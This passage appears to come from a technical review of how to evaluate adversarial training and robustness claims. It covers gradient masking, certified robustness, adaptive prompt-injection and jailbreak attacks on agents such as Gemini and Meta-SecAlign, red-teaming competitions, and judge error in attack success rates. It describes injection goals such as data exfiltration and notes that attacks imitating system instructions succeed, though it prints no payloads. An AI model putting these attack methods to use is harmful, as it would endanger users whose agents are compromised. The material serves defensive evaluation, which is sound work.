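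| A larger permitted change raises the success rate, and an unlimited change raises it to 100% | The attack is faulty, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole photograph |
| Attacks with full access beat attacks without it | The model's gradients are masked |
| Random changes don't find errors that the gradient attack misses | The model's gradients are masked |
| The attack breaks the control model | The attack has a bug, or is too weak to show a difference between the two models |

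Each check can expose a false result that the main test would miss. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports tests of defences that compress an image to remove the attacker's changes. Every model except Hyperprior failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large permitted change, and the researchers concluded that Hyperprior's robustness came from gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. PGD was stronger, as expected, except against one type of model, whose gradients the researchers identified as masked.

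It is best to make these comparisons image by image, because PGD may have the higher success rate overall and still miss many images that a gradient-free attack breaks. For the same reason, a check on a few images is weak evidence. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) sensibly blocks a claim of robustness if any one of four checks fails, but applies the checks to only one example per model and condition.

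A model can pass every check and still not be robust. Carlini and colleagues say their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that gradient-free attacks do badly against models with random components. If a model defeats both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, but for different reasons, we learn nothing from comparing them.

### Which checks work for language models

Testers can also check the strength of an attack on language models by trying it on the control model. If malicious emails succeed in only 3% of cases against an office assistant without adversarial training, a 1% success rate against the trained assistant is little evidence that the training helped. The tester needs stronger emails for a useful comparison.

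The check on the number of steps also carries over, with attempts in place of steps. If a case counts as broken when any attempt works, more attempts can't lower the attack success rate. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, an attacker who made more attempts would break more cases.

Attackers can usually write whatever they like, so there is no exact equivalent of an unlimited change. A tester can instead remove the obstacle the model is supposed to put in the attacker's way. For the office assistant, this means having the user ask it directly to forward the file. If it still doesn't forward the file, perhaps because the email tool is broken or the assistant refuses too much, its failure to obey a hidden instruction isn't evidence of robustness.

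Comparing attackers with and without full access is much less useful for attacks on text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) explains that gradients are a poor guide to these attacks, so an attack that doesn't use them may do better even when no gradients are masked. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, fluent prompts written by another language model broke one model far more often than gradient-guided token search did.

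Rando and colleagues also wrote that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. This may no longer be true, since GPT-Red has beaten human red-teamers on the same scenarios. But no automated attack on language models has AutoAttack's record of working across many defences without adjustment. *Auto-ART* (2026) also found no single procedure for detecting masking that also covers agents. Testers therefore have to use several different kinds of attack and adapt them to the model.

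### Certified robustness

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of weak attacks because it gives a lower limit on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper limit. For one small CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a proof shows that robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. But the model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

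Randomised smoothing makes proofs possible for larger models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and show it many copies of an image, each with different random noise added to the pixels. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the original classifier gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than:

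R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because the attacker can only move the centre of the noise. The noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the proportion of each label changes only gradually as the alteration grows. In the worst case, the attacker moves the image straight towards a flat boundary, and all the wrong answers lie beyond it. With two labels, a change of size d then lowers the probability of the right one to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this probability falls to 50% when d is 0.64, and the answer may change if d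 is any larger.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of images, using a model with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a model with 44% accuracy on unaltered images.

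The guarantee covers only changes that keep the image within a certain radius of the original. The radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 levels. The usual test on ImageNet allows a change of 4/255 to every colour value, which in an image of 224 by 224 pixels can add up to a distance of 6.1, about twice the largest radius Cohen and colleagues reported. Rotating the image slightly can also move it outside the certified radius.

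A better proof of the same kind can't extend that range. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same label probabilities would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can certify ranges with other shapes, but the developer still has to specify in advance which changes count as small. The office assistant's developer has no obvious way to do this, because the attacker can write an entirely new email.

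## Testing with attackers who adapt to the trained model

No proof covers every email an attacker might write, so the best available evidence that an office assistant is robust is that capable attackers tried to break that same assistant and failed. Adaptive attackers know how the defence works, revise their attacks after seeing how the model responds, or both.

### Knowledge of the defence and feedback from the model

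In an experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker succeeded more often when it knew how the defence worked. The experiment tested MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from text planted by an attacker, and MELON blocks it. An attacker that could query the system but knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON's design succeeded in 95%.

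Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the value of feedback. They had language models attack other language models in three scenarios, with up to 15 attempts each time. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defending model's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who started afresh at every attempt won none of 36. Both groups had the same number of attempts, so the difference came from learning. (In two of the 13 wins, the defending model approved code that the attacker had actually repaired, so 11 may be a fairer count.)

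Fifteen emails from a fixed list are therefore a much weaker test than 15 attempts by someone who reads the replies.

### How to run an adaptive test

The tester starts by telling the attacker how the defence works, including the kinds of attack in the training data. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know a system's design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

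Next, the tester fixes the budget in advance, such as 800 queries per task or 20 hours of a red-teamer's time, so that a developer can't stop the test while the results still look good. The rules should also state what feedback the attacker receives and whether the model has a memory of earlier attempts. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts and 31.5% when it did.

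The attacker then searches for attacks on the trained model, using the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, or people. In each case, the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. The scores need to distinguish near misses from clear failures, because if the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, the search is little better than random guessing.

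Attackers must put the same effort into the control model, including any hours spent adjusting the attack by hand, because attacks reused from another model often fail. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, which worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against other models. Those models came from different companies, so attacks would probably transfer better between two versions of the same model, but some of the difference would remain. Automated searches also depend heavily on luck, so each one is worth running several times.

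Finally, the tester reports the attack success rate at several budgets. The table shows why, with data from the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, which covered 21 scenarios and 315 contests per defending model.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
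| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

With a single attempt, all three models look almost perfectly robust. By the fifteenth, Gemini is clearly the weakest, and the overall rate is still rising. (The difference between the other two models is small enough to be chance.)

The measured success rate also depends on which model attacks. The same three models also served as attackers, and Claude won 16.8% of its contests when attacking, while GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defending model as the best single attacker did, but they also had three times as many contests. A developer who tests with one weak attacking model can therefore get a low success rate whether or not the training data made the defending model more robust.

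### Twelve published defences

The broadest adaptive test of language model defences so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Against most of the 12, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The most resistant was PIGuard, a separate model that screens text for injections, and attacks still succeeded against it in 71% of cases.

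Three of the 12 defences relied on training. Attacking models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and against StruQ. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but an automated search found successful attacks in 96% of cases. Many of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated system-level instructions.

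Nasr and colleagues attacked both Meta-SecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was trained from, so their results come close to a controlled comparison. A static attack succeeded in 35% of cases against the original model and 5% against the trained one, a difference of 30 percentage points. With up to 800 queries per case, the rates were 100% and 96%, a difference of four points.

The training did slow the attacker down. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. (These medians leave out the cases in which the search failed, so they slightly understate the difference.)

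The same static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so it could not have shown any benefit from further training. The search succeeded in 75% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That seems right for the model they tested, but it doesn't show that all adversarial training fails. They attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks, and they argue that training can make a model robust when the developer keeps optimising the attacks against it as it learns. Chen and colleagues later used the SecPO loss to train models on injections found by search, and these models resisted most adaptive attacks, which supports the distinction.

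### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind published in May 2025, is an unusually detailed account of adversarial training in a commercial model. It describes an attacker who wants an agent to reveal private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker can plant text in an email or calendar entry that the agent will read, but doesn't control the user's request or know the private information. While writing the text, the attacker can query the model and sometimes see the probabilities of its outputs.

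The attacker wants a text that works on as many users as possible:

x* = arg max over x of E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

Here x is the planted text, u is the user's request, d is the private information, and M(u, d, x) is the model's output given all three. A is 1 if that output contains a working command that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the requests and private information the attacker might encounter.

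Real attackers can't calculate this average because they can't see other people's conversations, but they can invent conversations and look for a text that works on those. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 conversations for each scenario and used different ones to develop the attacks than to test them, so a 90% success rate means that one text worked in 90% of the test conversations. This is harder for the attacker than the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, which allowed a different text for each case.

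Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. TAP and Actor-Critic use a language model to write and revise readable text, while Beam Search adds tokens that need not make sense. In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to create.

They then tried eight defences that work without retraining the model, such as paraphrasing the retrieved text or asking another model to check for injections. For each combination of defence and attack, they compared attack texts developed against the undefended model with ones developed against the defended model. Those developed against the defended model did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, adapting made the attack less effective, probably because the defended model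 gave less useful feedback to the search for attack texts. A tester should therefore try both kinds of text and count a case as broken if either works.

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added adversarial training. The researchers created conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They used the three attacks to find successful injections, then had a language model write thousands of variations. To get correct responses to train on, they warned the model not to reveal private information and kept the responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. The training combined these examples with reinforcement learning.

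The table compares the new model with Gemini 2.0. The researchers ran the attacks separately on each model. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
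| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a little over half of the original rate, though Shi and colleagues describe it as a reduction of about 47%. The biggest improvement was against Beam Search. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, and the search for its best text took 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 it took against Gemini 2.0. The calendar tool's unfamiliarity can't fully explain TAP's success, because the Actor-Critic rate fell further for the calendar than for email.

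Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than against adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

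Even the adaptive results don't isolate the effect of the training data, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, some of which may have made it easier to attack. Shi and colleagues think its greater general ability probably limited the improvement against TAP and Actor-Critic, and they had noticed before that models that follow instructions better can be more vulnerable. The training might therefore have helped more than the table shows. They also used the same three attack methods to generate the training data and to test the model, so we don't know how it would do against a different method.

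Adding a warning to the prompt made a larger difference in the calendar scenario. TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, it was 10.8%. But a warning never to reveal private information can interfere when a user wants to share some, and it may work better in this simple test than against more complicated attacks. Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as one of several layers of defence.

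### Human attackers

A thorough test includes human attackers, because people can try ideas that an automated search would miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the participants with their automated search on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario that the search attempted only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

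Automated attackers have since improved. GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by a wide margin on scenarios from another 2025 competition, run by Dziemian and colleagues. That competition is still the largest source of data on human prompt injections against recent models. It followed a spring 2025 challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), that covered 22 models and also allowed attacks through direct chat.

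In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply didn't reveal the attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Only about 0.5% of attempts on Opus succeeded, but participants made about 12,000 attempts and eventually broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. A longer competition would probably have produced more successes.

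The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the agent's conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action they needed to trigger. The organisers also turned off the separate filters that some companies use to block attacks. However, each attack had to work in a single turn, which made the test easier on the models.

A developer can use the same format to test adversarial training by entering both the trained model and the control model. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names for each participant and listed them in a different order, so people couldn't single out a model by reputation. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Assigning people to the two models at random and giving them equal time on each would make the comparison better controlled.

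### New attackers against retrained Go programs

The board game Go provides an older example of adaptive testing, where success is easy to judge because the attacker either wins or doesn't. Researchers found that KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, lost to simple strategies designed to exploit its mistakes. In the best-known strategy, the attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

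*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses: training on positions that people had constructed from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against newly trained attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these versions resisted the old attacks, but all three lost to new attackers trained specifically against them.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the programs had not learned a general defence even against a strategy that appeared in their training. This is stronger evidence against the training than losing to an entirely unfamiliar strategy would have been. There is little reason to expect an office assistant to be easier to defend, since it has to deal with anything someone can write in an email, while Go has fixed rules and a small board.

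### How attack and defence scale with computing power

A developer might respond to a new attacker with more adversarial training, and the attacker might respond by searching for longer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied which side gains more from extra computing power. They mostly used classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families of language models, for tasks such as recognising spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The main attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to append to a text.

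In each round of training, the researchers developed 200 new attacks against the current version of the model and added them to a growing collection. They then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. But when the attacker used more computing power on each text, the success rate rose smoothly again.

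Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computing power the attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender did more training. The relationship was roughly:

attacker's computing power ∝ (defender's computing power)^s

For every model size studied, s was less than 1, so the attacker could keep up by increasing computing power by a smaller factor than the defender did. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only twice as much computing power to keep up with a defender who did four times as much training.

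However, the formula compares how fast the developer's and attacker's computing requirements grow, not how large they are. The developer runs the training once, while the attacker in this experiment has to use more computing power for every text. Larger models needed more computing power to train but fewer examples, and attacking them took more computing power relative to the amount used in their original training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

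An attacker can also get around adversarial training by changing the attack. When the researchers moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, none of the models did well.

These figures are unlikely to predict how much compute an attacker would need against a current AI agent, because they come from small models and an attack designed to find short strings of tokens. But other developers can use the method by saving the model at several stages of adversarial training, attacking each version with several compute budgets, and measuring how quickly the compute needed for a successful attack rises.

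### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

One objection to adaptive testing is that it assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it holds out. A developer could reasonably reply that few criminals will spend a week attacking one AI office assistant, and that a defence can be useful even if an expert can break it. Shi and colleagues make a similar case for combining adversarial training with other defences. Making attacks harder deters some attackers and may push others towards methods that are easier to detect.

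The objection is sound in principle, but attackers with limited resources broke most of the defences above. Nasr and colleagues' search used at most 800 queries per case and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Meta-SecAlign's training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which would hardly slow an attacker. By contrast, the SecPO models still resisted most attacks after 800 attempts, which could seriously hinder an attacker who can send only a few emails before someone notices.

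Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can legitimately rely on attacks needing a lot of computing power, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computing power than anyone has, they argue, whereas many attackers can rent a cluster of processors for a day. A developer who claims that attacks now take more resources should therefore state how much more. One way is to report the number of queries, or the amount of money, an attacker needs to succeed in half of the cases against the control model and against the trained model. If the attacker never reaches half, the developer can report that the amount needed exceeds the largest budget tested.

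The cost of finding an attack also matters less if the attacker can reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Spending $10,000 to develop an email that works on one office assistant would rarely be worthwhile for a single victim. If the same email works on 100,000 users of that assistant, the cost is ten cents per user.

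## Counting and judging successful attacks

After running the attacks, the tester has to decide which attempts succeeded and how to combine the results into a success rate. These decisions can change the measured effect of adversarial training data by tens of percentage points, even when the models and attacks stay the same.

### Five rates from one set of results

Suppose a tester tries three kinds of malicious email against the office assistant. The tester uses each kind to pursue five goals, with four attempts per goal. The table shows how many of the four attempts worked.

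| Attack | Forward a file | Delete a meeting | Send a payment | Share a contact list | Change a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake IT notice | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake to-do list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake error message | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer could calculate any of these attack success rates from the table:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 9 of 60 attempts | 15% |
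| Per goal after four attempts, fake IT notice only | 2 of 5 goals | 40% |
| Per goal after four attempts, averaged over attacks | Average of 40%, 60% and 20% | 40% |
| Best single attack after four attempts | 3 of 5 goals, with the fake to-do list | 60% |
| Any attack succeeding | 4 of 5 goals | 80% |

The choice of rate also affects which attack looks strongest. The fake IT notice worked in four attempts and the fake to-do list in three, but the to-do list achieved more of the goals.

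All of these rates are valid. The per-attempt rate suits an attacker who can send only one email, and the last rate suits one who can make all 12 attempts. The last rate is also based on 12 attempts per goal instead of four, so it would probably be higher even if the three emails were equally effective for every goal.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. First, the rates have to estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which usually means the same goals, attack conditions, definition of success and way of combining attempts. Second, each rate has to measure its quantity accurately. Breaking the first condition is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

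Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings the model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of requests. GCG, which searches for tokens to append to the request, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG was scored on a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

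Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. At almost every setting, about 20% of single answers were harmful, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. *MIXAT* reports a similar pattern for an adversarially trained Llama 3. A tester should therefore run the control model and the trained model at the same temperature, preferably the one users will get.

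Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using an elaborate attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. The plain request, given the same number of attempts as the attack, is therefore a useful baseline.

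The goals also need checking, because some of those 160 requests were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps, even though all were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. A model that learns to refuse such questions will appear more robust even though it has only become less helpful.

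### Several versions of an attack

Most automated attacks have settings, and researchers often report only the version that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure, or VSM, shows how far the best version is from a typical one:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

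The VSM is 0 when all versions work equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version works. If the three emails in the example count as versions of one attack, the VSM is (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33, and the Union Coverage is 80%.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks using 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a language model rewrites a jailbreak after seeing the target model's reply. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code.

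| Attack and target | Versions | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Llama 3.1 looks fairly robust to the most effective single version of bijection learning, but an attacker who tried all 36 versions would succeed on 43% of the requests.

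Union Coverage is the more useful measure for testing a defence. VSM mainly describes the attack, and it depends heavily on which versions the researchers include. Adding ten useless versions would lower the mean and raise the VSM without making the model more vulnerable. However, Union Coverage can also rise just because more versions mean more attempts. Running the best version 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from variety.

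### At least one successful attack

*MIXAT* applies the same idea to entirely different attacks. Its "at least one" rate is the share of requests for which any of the attacks succeeds. The researchers tested several adversarially trained versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 40 harmful requests. They sent each request unchanged and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table compares the "at least one" rate with the average and the highest of the seven separate success rates.

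| Training | Average | Highest | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 (text attacks) | 21% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Shifts to the embeddings | 20% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Shifts inside the model's layers | 19% | 30% | 52.5% |
| MIXAT (rewritten requests and embedding shifts) | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

The three earlier methods have almost the same average attack success rate, but their at-least-one rates differ by up to 25 points and all exceed 50%. Compared with the undefended model, R2D2 reduced the average by 69 points but the at-least-one rate by only 22.5 points. The R2D2 model was trained on GCG attacks, which never succeeded against it, but persuasive rewriting succeeded on 65% of requests.

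MIXAT did much better, though its advantage varies between models. The paper's abstract gives at-least-one rates below 20% for MIXAT and above 50% for earlier defences. On Llama 3 8B, MIXAT's rate was 25%, compared with 40% for a publicly released model trained with shifts inside its layers. The test used only 40 requests, so that 15-point difference amounts to six requests.

### How the judge changes the result

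All of these rates depend on the judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the office assistant, a program can often check whether the confidential file went to the attacker's address. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because a model can respond without refusing and still give no useful help.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. They counted a request as broken if at least one answer was judged successful. The simplest judge, which counted any answer without a common refusal phrase as a success, gave an attack success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a Qwen3 model following written scoring rules gave 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

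Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request. The three procedures also chose among the 100 answers in different ways, so not all of the difference comes from the judges. When the model answered each request only once, all three procedures gave a rate of zero.

The gap was even wider for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Across three models, the search for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while Qwen3 gave it 2.7%. For Vicuna, an older open model, 31 of the 50 final answers were just the request translated back into English. But no judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for an attack that hides requests in fiction, while Qwen3 counted 37.3% of cases as successful.

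False alarms do more damage when each request is attempted more times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks when the model gives 50 harmless answers to each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers from models under attack. One automated judge had flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them. Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

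Judges would do better on a complete set of answers, because this sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But the attack success rate depends on the answers that judges flag. In one comparison, the attack that looked strongest became the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. It had generated many answers to each request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

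Using several judges does not reliably prevent judging errors. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong, so a tester needs human labels for at least a sample of the answers.

### Correcting for judge errors

Human labels make it possible to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity, the share of failures that it recognises. The rate the judge reports is then a mixture of real successes and false alarms:

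observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models used as judges.

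Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and labels 5% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 26 succeeded, and the judge correctly labelled 21 of them but also labelled 29 of the 974 failures as successes. More than half of the reported successes were therefore false alarms, despite the judge's high specificity.

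To estimate both error rates, researchers must also label answers that the judge marked as failures, since some of these may be successful attacks that the judge missed. The confidence interval for the corrected rate should account for the uncertainty in these estimates.

The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by five points. In that case, the tester needs a better judge or more human labels.

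### When judge errors differ between the models

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on the control model and the trained model, the observed difference between them is:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the judge above, a real improvement of ten percentage points would measure as 7.7. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its errors make a real improvement look smaller, but on average they can't create a false one.

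A comparison between models can be distorted if the judge's error rates differ between them. This can happen because adversarial training often changes how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. One trained model might learn to open every answer with a refusal, even when it goes on to help the attacker, and the judge might miss many of those successes. Another might respond to attacks with garbled text, which the judge often mistakes for harmful content. The table gives invented figures for both models.

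| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 90% | 90% | 26% |
| Trained, opens with a refusal | 20% | 60% | 97% | 14% |
| Trained, produces garbled text | 10% | 90% | 81% | 26% |

Training left the first model's true attack success rate unchanged and halved the second's, but the measured rates show a 12-point improvement for the first and none for the second.

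A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still report a difference in attack success rates that doesn't exist. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

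*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that defences may add to judging errors. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. The researchers didn't test any adversarially trained models, so we don't know how large the effect is for them. The safest approach is to have people label answers from the control and trained models without knowing which is which, and then correct each model's attack success rate separately.

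### Pairing each attack with the plain request

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can include harmful answers that the model would have given without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures these separately. It sends each of 264 harmful requests to a model once in plain form, then again in disguised forms produced by known jailbreak methods. The model settings, judge and scoring rules stay the same, so the change in results measures the effect of the disguise:

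Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase was greatest for violent crime, where the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. The share under attack is an average over 11 methods, so it doesn't show how many requests would get an unsafe answer under at least one method.

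A developer can test adversarial training by applying this design to both the control model and the trained model. Suppose the control model gives unsafe answers to 5% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones, and the trained model gives them to 1% and 15%. The rate on disguised requests falls by ten points, but the gap between disguised and plain requests shrinks by only six, from 20 points to 14, because the rate on plain requests also falls by four.

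The gap alone can mislead. A model that answers 20% of harmful requests in either form has a gap of zero, but is less safe than one whose rate rises from 1% to 10%.

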